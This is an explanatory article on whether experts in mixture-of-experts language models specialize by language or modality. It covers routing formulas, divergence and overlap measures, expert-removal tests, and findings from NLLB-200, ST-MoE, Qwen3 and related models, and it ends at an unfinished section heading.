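# Language and modality specialization in mixture-of-experts models

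## What does it mean for an expert to specialize?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each piece of input. A component called the router picks which ones. This lets a model have many more parameters than it uses at each step, which makes the design popular for large language models. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) name Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 among the models that use it.

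Anyone who can run a mixture-of-experts model can log which experts the router chooses. In models trained on many languages, the logs often show that certain experts receive mostly text in one language or a few related ones. In models that take images as well as text, certain experts often receive mostly pieces of images. Division by subject matter, such as medicine or mathematics, usually looks weaker. These patterns led to the claim that experts divide most robustly by language and modality (the kind of input, image or text). This claim is hard to check because researchers use "specialize" for several different observations and, as Falke and colleagues note, no metric for specialization is widely accepted.

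### From hidden state to expert

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The vector that enters a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

In an ordinary layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and then a feed-forward network processes each vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention but replaces the single feed-forward network with $E$ of them, called experts. So even if the experts divided perfectly by language, all languages would still pass through the same attention.

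Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write out the steps. The router is a matrix $P$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state $h$ gives one score per expert:

$$g = P h$$

The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores; call this set $S$. It turns scores into positive weights $w_i$, usually with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce, where $f_i$ is the $i$-th expert:

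$$y = \sum_{i \in S} w_i \, f_i(h)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, selects the two with the highest scores for each token, and computes scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for some token. Softmax over the top two scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's. The other two experts do not process this token. Some designs compute the softmax over all experts before selecting, and others use a different function. Some also add experts that process every token, so these experts cannot show any division of tokens. Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next.

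The router has no other input. It gets no label for the language and no flag for images. Because it is a linear map, tokens with nearly the same hidden state must also get nearly the same scores:

$$\lVert P h_a - P h_b \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert h_a - h_b \rVert$$

Here $\lVert P \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version of this bound and check it on five trained models. Tokens with very different hidden states can still get similar scores. But if a router separates French from Japanese, the hidden states for the two languages must already differ, and anything else that differs along with language could be the real cause of the separation.

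During training, routers tend to collapse without intervention, sending most tokens to a handful of experts while the rest learn little. Load balancing counteracts this. One common method is an extra training loss, $E \sum_i f_i \bar{w}_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $\bar{w}_i$ is its average router weight. With four experts, an even spread gives a loss of 1, and a spread of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 in both quantities gives 1.36. The other common method is a learned bias for each expert, which training raises when the expert gets too few tokens and lowers when it gets too many. Both methods balance the load over a pool of tokens, and Falke and colleagues' experiments suggest that the size of that pool is the setting that matters most for specialization.

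An image encoder cuts a picture into small patches and converts them into vectors of the same size as those of text tokens. The model places these vectors in the sequence next to the words of the prompt, and the same layers and routers process both. One picture can take up many tokens. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, report maximums of 1,280 tokens per image in Qwen3-VL, 1,024 in Kimi-VL and 280 in Gemma-4.

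The model's architecture also affects what an expert can receive. Many translation models are encoder-decoders, in which one stack of layers, the encoder, processes the source sentence and a second stack, the decoder, generates the translation. Experts in the encoder therefore process the source language, while those in the decoder process mainly the target language. Most current chat models are decoder-only, so a single stack handles the prompt and the answer as one sequence, drawing on the same experts for both.

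### Counting where the tokens go

Every measure of specialization starts from a log of which experts the router chose for each token, or how strongly it weighted them. The simplest summary is routing frequency, which papers compute in at least three ways.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, take the share of a language's tokens that reach a given expert. For a group of tokens $D$ this is

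$$p_i = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[\, i \in S(x) \,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if expert $i$ is among those selected for token $x$ and 0 otherwise. Each token goes to $k$ experts, so these frequencies sum to $k$. Ge and colleagues instead take the share of a group's expert selections, which sums to one and equals the token share divided by $k$. The difference is only a constant, but it changes what counts as a high number, as the even shares below show for seven models that recur in this literature.

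| Model (builder) | Input | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Even share of tokens | Even share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE (Ai2) | text | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE (Microsoft) | text | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | text | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | text | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | text, images | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
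| Kimi-VL-A3B (Moonshot AI) | text, images | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (Google) | text, images | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 0.8% |

The third way is to average the router's softmax weights over all the tokens in a passage, so that even an expert that narrowly missed selection contributes to the measure. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, and found that counting selections gave more jagged and variable distributions. They still use counts to identify individual specialized experts.

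All three describe how one group of tokens spreads over the experts. The mix of tokens an expert receives can mislead, because it also depends on how many tokens of each kind went in. In the image-and-question prompts that Ge and colleagues ran through Qwen3-VL, image tokens outnumber text tokens 18 to 1. An expert with no preference, which receives 1% of the selections made for image tokens and 1% of those made for text tokens, therefore gets 18 image tokens for every text token. Its raw text share is 1/19, or about 5%, so it looks like a vision expert on a chart.

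The remedy is to give each modality equal weight:

$$\text{balanced text share} = \frac{P(e \mid \text{text})}{P(e \mid \text{text}) + P(e \mid \text{image})}$$

where $P(e \mid \text{text})$ is expert $e$'s share of the text selections in its layer. The expert with no preference now scores 1% / (1% + 1%), or 50%, as it should. This is a large correction. On the raw share, 60% of all experts in Qwen3-VL fall below 5% text.

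Sampling equal numbers of tokens can achieve the same thing. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) drew 3,840 image patches and 3,840 text tokens before counting. Comparisons between languages need the same care, since a tokenizer may split a sentence into far more pieces in Bengali than in English. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by computing each language's frequencies separately before comparing them.

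### How far apart are two groups?

To compare two groups over a whole layer, most papers use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two groups' shares of selections over the $E$ experts, and let $m$ be their midpoint, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits and ranges from 0, when the two groups use the experts identically, to 1, when they have no expert in common. The shares have to sum to one, so token shares that sum to $k$ must first be divided by $k$. Otherwise the result is $k$ times too large.

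Suppose a layer divides French among its four experts in shares of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and Japanese in shares of (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4). The midpoint is 0.25 for every expert. The French half of the formula is 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4), which is 0.542 − 0.264, or 0.278. The Japanese half is the same, so the divergence is 0.278 bits. If the shares are instead (0.3, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.25, 0.25, 0.3), the divergence is about 0.015 bits, which indicates only a slight difference between the languages. In the first example, each language sends four fifths of its traffic to a different pair of experts, yet the divergence is only a little more than a quarter of the maximum. Values of 0.2 or 0.3 therefore indicate a strong division.

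A layer can be perfectly load-balanced and strongly divided at the same time. In the first example, if the model processes as much French as Japanese, each expert receives exactly a quarter of all traffic. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports the same combination in trained models, where differences in routing between domains grow towards the deeper layers while overall imbalance follows a different pattern across layers.

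Papers report several variants of this divergence, and they are not interchangeable. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports the square root, which is a true distance because the value for two groups is never more than the sum of their values to a third. Several pairs of groups can therefore go on one scale. Bandarkar and colleagues divide the divergence by the difference between $\log E$ and the average entropy of the two distributions. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is high when a group spreads over many experts and low when it concentrates on a few. In their models, entropy falls from layer to layer, and concentrated distributions can diverge more, so the uncorrected divergence partly reflects the fall in entropy. *RA-MoE* (2026), which covers fine-tuning for new languages, uses the same correction.

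The correction has a side effect that a third pair of distributions brings out.

| Shares over four experts | Divergence (bits) | Square root | Entropy-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.278 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| (0.3, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.25, 0.25, 0.3) | 0.015 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

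The strong division and the faint one both score the maximum of 1. The divergence equals the entropy of the midpoint minus the average entropy of the two groups, so the numerator and denominator are equal whenever the midpoint is perfectly even. In effect, the normalized version gives the fraction of the groups' unevenness that distinguishes them from each other. In the last row, both groups are quite uneven but mostly in the same direction, so the figure drops to 0.08. The normalized version is useful for comparing layers, which is Bandarkar and colleagues' purpose, but it is a poor guide to the size of a division. Normalized figures from one paper are also not comparable with plain ones from another.

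Entropy describes how one group uses the experts, without comparing it to other groups. In the first row, both languages have an entropy of 1.72 bits, equivalent to even use of about 3.3 experts, although they favour opposite pairs. A language with low entropy concentrates on a few experts, but other languages may well concentrate on the same ones.

Small samples also inflate the divergence. Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, and because the divergence is never negative, these differences don't cancel out. With four experts and 50 selections per group, two groups with identical routing probabilities will show an average divergence of about 0.02 bits, more than the slight preference in the second row produces. The problem grows with the number of experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) scores each expert by the divergence between the mix of token types it receives and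 the average mix in its layer. To correct for sample size, it draws the same number of tokens at random from the average mix and subtracts the score that draw would get.

### When an expert counts as exclusive

A divergence describes a whole layer. To point at particular experts, researchers set a threshold, and the thresholds vary enormously. For languages, Chen and colleagues divide an expert's routing frequency for one language by the sum of its frequencies for all the languages in the study:

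$$W_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{p_i^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell'} p_i^{(\ell')}}$$

They consider only the 15 experts each language uses most in a layer, and call one of them exclusive to language $\ell$ if $W_i^{(\ell)}$ exceeds 0.4. With ten languages, an expert with no preference scores 0.1, so a score above 0.4 shows a clear preference. The expert may still not be exclusive in the everyday sense, since the other nine languages can account for more than half of the total.

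Ge and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a vision-exclusive expert's image share must be more than ten times its text share and must also exceed the even share $1/E$. The first condition alone means that images make up more than 10/11, or about 91%, of the expert's balanced traffic. By this rule, 727 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-VL are vision-exclusive. The count depends on the rule, and rises to 983 if the only requirement is that text makes up at most 5% of an expert's balanced traffic. All 983 also meet the ten-to-one ratio, so at least 256 of them must fail the second condition. Those experts receive almost no text, but they also receive no more than an even share of the image tokens.

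A label can also be accurate for the comparison it came from but describe only part of what an expert responds to. *RouterInterp* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to decompose hidden states into thousands of narrow features, then takes the 20 that best predict each expert's selection. Grouped by meaning, those 20 features fall into an average of 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. An expert selected more often for French tokens may respond just as strongly to half a dozen things unrelated to French.

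### Preference and dependence

Everything so far concerns routing preference, the observed tendency of a group of tokens to go to an expert. It is tempting to conclude that the group needs the expert. That is a separate claim, about functional dependence, and testing it means taking the expert away and seeing what breaks. For a set of experts $S$ and some measure of performance $A$, such as accuracy on questions in one language, a reasonable definition is

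$$\text{dependence} = [A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{without } S}] - [A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{without } R}]$$

where $R$ stands for random sets of the same size, averaged over several draws. The second bracket is there because removing experts at all may do some damage, whichever ones they are.

Researchers remove an expert in one of two ways. They can bar the router from selecting it, which sends each of its tokens to the next-best expert and tests whether other experts can stand in. Or they can leave the routing alone and set the expert's output to zero, which tests whether its contribution mattered.

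A router's preference for an expert doesn't always mean the model depends on it, because experts overlap. A token's output is a sum over several experts, added to a hidden state that already carries a good deal of information, and when one expert is removed, another may do its work about as well. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) therefore treats its routing patterns as only correlations until individual experts have been switched off. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested four statistics, including how often an expert is used, and found that none reliably predicted the effect of removing an expert in three language models. They removed one expert at a time and tested on English text, so their results don't show what happens when all the experts favoured for a language are removed at once. The results are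 still a good reason not to infer an expert's importance from how often it is used.

### Five tests of robustness

Calling language and modality the most robust lines of division between experts combines several claims that need separate tests. For example, a division could be large in one model but absent in another, or it could appear in every model without being useful.

1. The division appears unprompted in many models. Some designers assign experts to images or text by hand, or add a loss that rewards separation. An imposed division of this sort is no evidence of what routers learn without such help. The relevant cases are emergent ones, like the preference for image or text that Marsili and colleagues describe in Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma-4. Models from a single builder tend to share data and training methods, so a spread of builders counts for more than a long list of versions.

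2. It exceeds other divisions on the same measure. Bandarkar and colleagues applied their normalized divergence to medical and mathematical text as well as to languages, and found that the topics differed less from general English than the languages did. Their comparison is not quite even, because the passages in different languages are translations of one another, while the medical and mathematical collections differ from the general one in format as well as subject. Topic is not the only rival, either. Marsili and colleagues find that the hidden states of text tokens group by part of speech more than by domain, which makes grammar a competitor that language has to beat.

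3. It survives controls for simpler causes. Languages differ in script, in vocabulary and in how finely the tokenizer cuts their words. Image tokens differ from text tokens in their place in the prompt and in arriving in long unbroken runs. Any of these can shift the hidden state, and the router responds to the hidden state alone. A control holds one factor fixed while the other varies, for instance by comparing the same language in two scripts.

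4. It persists through training and scale. The builders of OpenMoE, an early open model, observed that a token goes to much the same experts whatever its context. Wang and colleagues found the opposite in gpt-oss-20b, especially in later layers, and suspect that OpenMoE had not trained for long enough. A language division could be a similar artefact of small or half-trained models, and only measurements at several stages and sizes can rule that out.

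5. Removing the experts has a specific cost. Specific means that the damage exceeds that from removing a random set of the same size, and also that it falls on the group in question more than on others. Ge and colleagues make the comparison with random sets. Chen and colleagues remove the experts of other languages and check whether the target language suffers. If experts fail the comparison with random sets, they are no more necessary than any others. If their removal hurts every language alike, they are doing general work under a misleading label. A division can do well on the other four tests and still fail here: in all three of Ge and colleagues' models, removing the vision-exclusive experts cost no more than removing a random set.

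## Do experts in translation models divide by language?

Much of the early evidence on language experts comes from two 2022 models whose results seem to conflict. In NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, related languages tend to share experts and unrelated ones mostly use different sets. In ST-MoE, a general language model from Google, the same experts handled English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Both are encoder-decoders and predate the decoder-only models most people use today, so their results can't settle the question for current systems.

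NLLB ("No Language Left Behind") translates between any two of 202 languages. Its largest version has 54.5 billion parameters, with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. Every fourth layer is a mixture-of-experts layer, which makes six in the encoder and six in the decoder. Each of these twelve layers has 128 experts and routes each token to two of them. The 1,536 experts hold about 95% of the model's parameters.

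NLLB also receives a tag naming the source language before the source sentence, and a tag for the target language in the decoder. Attention can carry this information into every token's hidden state, and so to the routers. A chat model usually has to infer the language from the text alone, so a translation model is a good place to look for experts that divide by language.

### Averaging the router's choices

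*No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) examines what the routers learned in a smaller model built for experiments. The model has 64 experts in every second layer and covers 53 languages. Its training data include 110 translation directions, of which 45 are out of English, 45 are into English and 20 are between other languages.

The test text was FLORES-200, a set of English sentences from Wikipedia that professionals translated into all the other languages, so content and topic are the same in every language. At each step, the decoder received the correct translation up to that point instead of its own output, so its routers processed genuine text in the target language.

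For each token $t$, the researchers recorded the router's softmax weights over all 64 experts, before it selected the top two. Call this list of weights $G_t$. They averaged it over all the tokens $T_\ell$ in a language $\ell$:

$$G_\ell = \frac{1}{|T_\ell|} \sum_{t \in T_\ell} G_t$$

In encoder layers the tokens come from sentences with $\ell$ as the source language, and in decoder layers from sentences with $\ell$ as the target. The researchers then compared every pair of languages by cosine similarity:

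$$\cos(G_a, G_b) = \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a \rVert \, \lVert G_b \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when two languages weight the experts in the same proportions and 0 when they share no experts. In the earlier four-expert examples, the cosine between French and Japanese is 0.47 for the strong division and 0.96 for the faint one. So the cosine stays high unless the division is quite strong.

How much experts divide by language depends on the layer. In the decoder's last mixture-of-experts layer, different languages go to different sets of experts, and languages of the same family go to similar sets. This similarity is clearest in the Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Yoruba and Swahili. Sindhi and Urdu also go to similar sets of experts, as do Yue and Mandarin Chinese. The first encoder layer separates languages too, but less. The last encoder layer and the first decoder layer appear not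 to separate languages.

Part of this fits what each half of the model does. The encoder starts with words in a particular language and has to produce a representation that the decoder can turn into any other language, so language should matter less towards the encoder's end. The decoder's last layers have to choose words in the target language. The neutral layer at the start of the decoder is harder to explain, because its inputs are also words in the target language.

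The evidence is mostly visual. Costa-jussà and colleagues show heat maps of the cosines and two-dimensional projections of the routing vectors, coloured by language family and by script, and judge that the last decoder layer separates languages mainly by family. Script alone could not produce the Atlantic-Congo block, because its languages use the Latin alphabet, as do languages from other families such as French, Finnish and Vietnamese. But Sindhi and Urdu share both a family and the Arabic script, so they do not show which one matters. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) repeats the analysis with a wider set of languages and again finds that they separate late in the decoder but not late in the encoder. The groups that stand out in its heat maps include six Arabic dialects and the languages written in Devanagari, the script of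 Hindi. Because the Devanagari group is defined by script, it remains unclear exactly what the routers respond to.

### Why English takes up so many experts

Elbayad, Sun and Bhosale (2022), in *Fixing MoE Over-Fitting on Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation*, studied six versions of a 64-expert design that differ in how strongly training guards against overfitting. For each translation direction, they counted how many experts it takes to cover half of the tokens, using only the router's first choice for each token. If a direction used all experts evenly, the count would be 32, and a low count means that the direction relies on a few experts.

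Translating into English uses more decoder experts than translating into other languages, and translating into languages with little training data uses the fewest. When English is the source, the decoder experts differ between target languages, but the encoder behaves much the same. When English is the target, the late encoder layers vary little between source languages, which agrees with the neutral layer in the heat maps.

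The training data explain much of the difference between English and the other languages. Almost all the sentence pairs include English, and the model trains on each pair in both directions, so about half of the text that the decoder learns to produce is English. In addition to load balancing, training limits each expert to at most $2T/64$ tokens in a batch of $T$ tokens. Since each token goes to two experts, that limit is exactly an even share. English therefore has to occupy about half of the decoder's experts, even if no expert mixes languages.

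Kongo, a language of central Africa, is at the other extreme. It is the target in about 550,000 of roughly 1.7 billion training examples, or 0.03%. An even share for one expert is 1.6%, about fifty times as much. An expert that processed only Kongo would receive very few tokens, and the balancing loss would push the router to send it others. Small languages in a model like this can hardly avoid sharing experts. But their size does not determine which languages they share with, so the routers learned the grouping by family.

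Elbayad and colleagues also tested whether the router's choices matter. They replaced the two selected experts with two random ones, ran each model twice with different random seeds, and measured how much translation quality fell. Translation between two non-English languages lost the most quality, followed by translation out of English and then translation into English. Within each group, directions with little training data generally lost more. The researchers conclude that a considerable number of decoder experts serve English, which would make a random pick more likely to be suitable when translating into English.

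That reading is plausible, but random routing destroys every division among the experts at once, including any between nouns and punctuation within a single language. The test shows that the experts are not interchangeable, and that they are least interchangeable outside English, but it can't show that language is the reason. The versions trained with heavier protection against overfitting lost less under random routing, which suggests that their experts had specialized less.

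### Translating with a fifth of the experts

A more direct approach is to choose experts by language and see whether the model can work with those alone. Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022), in *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, did this with the full 54.5-billion-parameter model to reduce its memory use. The model needs at least four 32 GB graphics processors, but it can run on one after 80% of the experts are removed.

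They ranked the experts in each layer by a measure they call importance:

$$\text{imp}(e) = \text{top}_1(e) \times \exp(\text{conf}(e))$$

Here $\text{top}_1(e)$ is the share of tokens for which expert $e$ is the router's first choice, and $\text{conf}(e)$ is the average weight it receives on those tokens. Because the weight lies between 0 and 1, the exponential can change an expert's importance by a factor of at most 2.7, so importance depends mainly on how often the router picks the expert first. In a trial with 75% of the experts removed, ranking them by this frequency alone worked almost exactly as well.

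The best practical scheme kept 288 of the 1,536 experts, 36 in each encoder layer and 12 in each decoder layer, with no further training. Koishekenov and colleagues chose the encoder experts by source language and the decoder experts by target language. For comparison, they also tested a single set of 288 experts for all languages, chosen from statistics pooled over all translation directions. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation. A separate 3.3-billion-parameter model with the same architecture but no experts serves as a baseline.

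| Directions | Full model | 288 experts, chosen by language | 288 experts, same for all | Model without experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource to high-resource | 45.41 | 45.35 | 43.20 | 44.18 |
| High-resource to low-resource | 38.98 | 39.10 | 37.60 | 38.30 |
| High-resource to very low-resource | 31.89 | 31.82 | 31.68 | 31.45 |
| Average over all directions, 53 languages | 36.81 | 36.61 | 35.34 | 35.81 |

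Keeping the right fifth of the experts lowers the score by just 0.2 points on average, and by 0.28 points across all 202 languages and 40,602 directions. The loss is somewhat larger on spBLEU, another overlap score, which falls from 17.48 to 16.97 on average over all languages. Koishekenov and colleagues attribute the difference to occasional translations that begin correctly but then repeat themselves or drift into unrelated text, which lowers spBLEU more.

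The small loss isn't in itself evidence of a language division, because many experts in this model are redundant for every language. Removing the same half of them for all directions did no measurable harm. The comparison between the two sets of 288 is stronger evidence, since choosing experts by language scores 1.27 points higher on average than using one common set. That difference is larger than the full model's gain over the model without experts.

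However, the advantage varies widely with the amount of training data. When both languages are high-resource, with at least a million training sentence pairs, choosing experts by language gains 2.15 points. When the target has fewer than 100,000 pairs, the gain is close to zero, and between two such languages the common set scores slightly higher, 26.84 against 26.62. On spBLEU, choosing by language still helps those targets, but far less than it helps high-resource ones. Perhaps the languages with little data rely on the same few experts, which would then rank high in the pooled statistics too. Or these translations may be so weak that the choice of experts hardly matters.

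Engmann and colleagues, who removed single experts, found that how often an expert is used is a poor guide to the damage caused by removing it. In Koishekenov and colleagues' experiment, frequency of use is a good guide to which experts a translation can do without. The two findings are compatible because Koishekenov and colleagues removed the least-used experts in bulk and kept the most-used ones. Their experiment therefore shows that a language's most-used experts are nearly sufficient for translating it, but does not test whether those experts are necessary.

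### How much do the retained experts overlap?

Koishekenov and colleagues then compared the sets of experts that different language pairs retain. This time they kept 25% of the experts, with equal numbers in the encoder and the decoder. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of experts that two sets have in common divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

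Two random sets that each contain a quarter of the experts in every layer would share 6.25% of all experts and together cover 43.75%, an overlap of about 14%. The overlap expected by chance is somewhat higher if the sets contain more experts from some layers than from others, as this selection method allows.

In the decoder, Koishekenov and colleagues report an overlap of 68–87% between language pairs with the same target and 13–39% between pairs with different targets. An overlap of 13% is no more than chance. Pairs that translate into English are an exception to the first range, with overlaps of 55–70% in the paper's table. This would be consistent with English as a target being spread over so many experts that the choice among them varies more with the source language.

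In the encoder, two language pairs with the same source language retain exactly the same experts, because the encoder never receives the target language. Different source languages overlap by 30–50%, well above chance. The encoder experts are partly specific to a language but much more widely shared than those in the decoder. The decoder also concentrates its traffic on fewer experts. When Koishekenov and colleagues used a single threshold to set how many experts each layer kept, an average of 335 of the 384 retained experts were in the encoder and 49 in the decoder. The threshold kept more decoder experts for high-resource target languages than for very low-resource ones, which matches what Elbayad and colleagues saw in the smaller model.

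Relatedness explains some of the overlap between target languages, but probably not all of it. French and Asturian, both Romance languages, share 31–39% of their retained decoder experts, while Urdu and Korean, which belong to different families, share 30–37%. When Koishekenov and colleagues grouped languages by the importance of every decoder expert, Russian was grouped with its relative Belarusian, and Portuguese with its relatives Asturian and French. They also describe a group containing Yue Chinese, Korean and Japanese as linguistically related, although their own list of languages puts the three in separate families. Experts can divide by language without following language families, and something other than descent, such as borrowed vocabulary or word order, may bring these three together.

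### A model whose experts mixed languages

As Koishekenov and colleagues acknowledge, the ST-MoE paper reached a different conclusion, that its model's encoder experts specialized, but not by language. ST-MoE learned to fill in blanks. Training replaces short spans of a text with one marker each. The encoder processes the text with the gaps, and the decoder produces the missing words.

The multilingual version was trained on web text in more than 100 languages. It has six mixture-of-experts layers in the encoder and six in the decoder, each with 32 experts. Its developers ran a batch of text through it, checked by hand which tokens went to each encoder expert, and listed notable cases.

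| What the expert mainly receives | Examples of its tokens |
|---|---|
| Gap markers | the markers themselves, with an occasional "to" |
| Numbers | $50, 20, 17, 22:30, 2016 |
| Conjunctions and articles | of, their, this, von, le, les, la, 的, の |
| Prepositions and conjunctions | for, from, because, pour, par, à, 和, と, で |
| Proper names and products | Apple, iOS, CPU, PC, Scand |

In the fourth row, the same expert processes English "for", French "pour", and Chinese and Japanese words that have a similar function. These experts specialize by grammatical role across languages.

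ST-MoE attributes the lack of specialization by language to load balancing. Training balanced the experts within small groups of tokens, each usually made up of two to four sequences, with each sequence in a single language. Suppose that each of 32 languages had its own expert, and that a group contained four sequences of equal length in four languages. Four of the 32 experts would receive all the tokens. With one expert per token and router weights that match, the balancing loss described earlier would be 32 × 4 × (1/4)², or 8, compared with a minimum of 1 for an even spread. If the same routing were balanced over a large pool in which all 32 languages appeared equally often, each expert would get 1/32 of the tokens and the loss would be 1. Balancing within groups that contain only a few languages therefore pushes every expert to take every language.

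The explanation is sound as a mechanism, but the builders did not show that this happened in their model. When they tried balancing over a global pool, balance and performance usually got worse, and they left the matter for future work.

### How far do the two results conflict?

Less than the headlines suggest, because the two groups mostly looked in different places.

| | NLLB-200 and its smaller version | Multilingual ST-MoE |
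|---|---|---|
| Task | translation, with language tags | filling in blanks |
| Experts per layer | 128 in the full model, 64 in the smaller one | 32 |
| Pool for balancing | mini-batch | usually two to four sequences |
| Evidence | average routing by language; removal of experts | hand-picked tokens |
| Encoder | weak division, neutral in the last layer | no language division found |
| Decoder | strong division in the last layer | not part of the language analysis |

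The NLLB and ST-MoE findings are nearly compatible for the encoder. NLLB's encoder separates languages only weakly, and a list of sample tokens would not reveal a weak division. An expert could receive three times as much French as its neighbours and still receive many English and Japanese tokens. ST-MoE's examples are good evidence against exclusive language experts in the layers they come from, but they provide little evidence about milder preferences.

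ST-MoE's language analysis did not cover the decoder, where NLLB's division is strongest. ST-MoE also examined the decoder of an English-only version and found hardly any specialization. The gap markers, for example, were spread almost evenly over the decoder experts. But filling short gaps in a text is a different task from writing whole sentences in a language named by a tag.

NLLB shows that experts trained on many languages can divide by language. It also used load balancing, so balancing alone does not prevent the division. Small groups could still explain the result in ST-MoE, because NLLB computed its balancing loss over a mini-batch. Each NLLB training step covered about a million tokens, whereas a group in ST-MoE's encoder held about 2,000. If each processor computed the loss on its own part of the batch, the loss covered fewer than a million tokens, but these could still include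 many more languages than the handful of sequences in an ST-MoE group.

The two models also differ in their task, language tags and number of experts, any of which could have contributed, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the pool. That requires experiments in which only the pool changes, like those Falke and colleagues later ran.

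## Where do general-purpose language models divide experts by language?

General-purpose language models divide experts by language mostly in their first and last layers. In the middle layers, a French or Chinese sentence goes to much the same experts as its English translation, provided the model handles the language well. NLLB shows a similar pattern, with languages separating somewhat in the early encoder layers, overlapping in the late encoder and early decoder layers, and separating most clearly in the late decoder layers. General-purpose models develop this pattern with a single stack of layers and no language tags.

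The main evidence comes from two studies. Bandarkar and colleagues compared four decoder-only models, each from a different developer, and Chen and colleagues examined one of those models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in more detail.

### Divergence from English, layer by layer

Bandarkar and colleagues ran parallel text in English and 12 other languages through Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. The text came from FLORES-200, which the NLLB researchers also used. The languages ranged from French and Chinese to Odia, spoken in eastern India, and Bambara, spoken mainly in Mali.

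Translations rarely line up token by token, so the researchers compared whole sentences. For each layer, they computed the entropy-normalized divergence $D$ between the average router weights for sentence $i$ in language $\ell$, written $q_i^{(\ell)}$, and those for its English version. They then averaged over all $N$ sentences:

$$\mathrm{Div}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(q_i^{(\mathrm{en})},\, q_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

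Both texts cover the same subject, but the figure would not fall to zero even for two English paraphrases, because different words go to different experts.

The divergence from English is U-shaped across the layers, high in the first and last and low in between. The pattern is clearest in Qwen3, where all 12 languages show it. Each of the other models departs from it in some way.

| Model | Layers | Divergence from English across the layers | Layers the researchers treat as the middle |
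|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | U-shaped for every language | 8–35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | U-shaped, but higher at the start than at the end | 4–19 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | U-shaped only without the first two layers | 8–17 |
| OLMoE | 16 | U-shaped for French and Chinese, but not for most other languages | none given |

OLMoE was trained on English and is poor at most other languages. Only French and Chinese, which it can process to some extent, show a clear U-shaped curve. This suggests that a model has to learn a language reasonably well before its middle layers process it like English. Further training might change OLMoE's curves, and *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) uses entropy and divergence to study the model's routing for that purpose.

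Phi is odder because its first layer sends every language to the same few experts, which makes the divergence there very low. Bandarkar and colleagues checked this and could not explain it, though they suspect very poor load balancing. Low divergence can evidently arise without sophisticated sharing between languages.

The U is high at the start because the first layers receive vectors for particular words and word fragments, most of which belong to one language or a few. It is high at the end because the last layers have to predict the next token, which is nearly always in the same language as the text so far. A decoder-only model predicts the next token at every position, so its last layers have to predict French words even when it is only processing a French text.

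Chen and colleagues found the same shape in Qwen3 with the plain Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the shape doesn't depend on the entropy correction. Routing was most similar in the middle layers for all nine language pairs they plotted. The curve was flatter for related languages than for distant ones.

### How strong is the preference?

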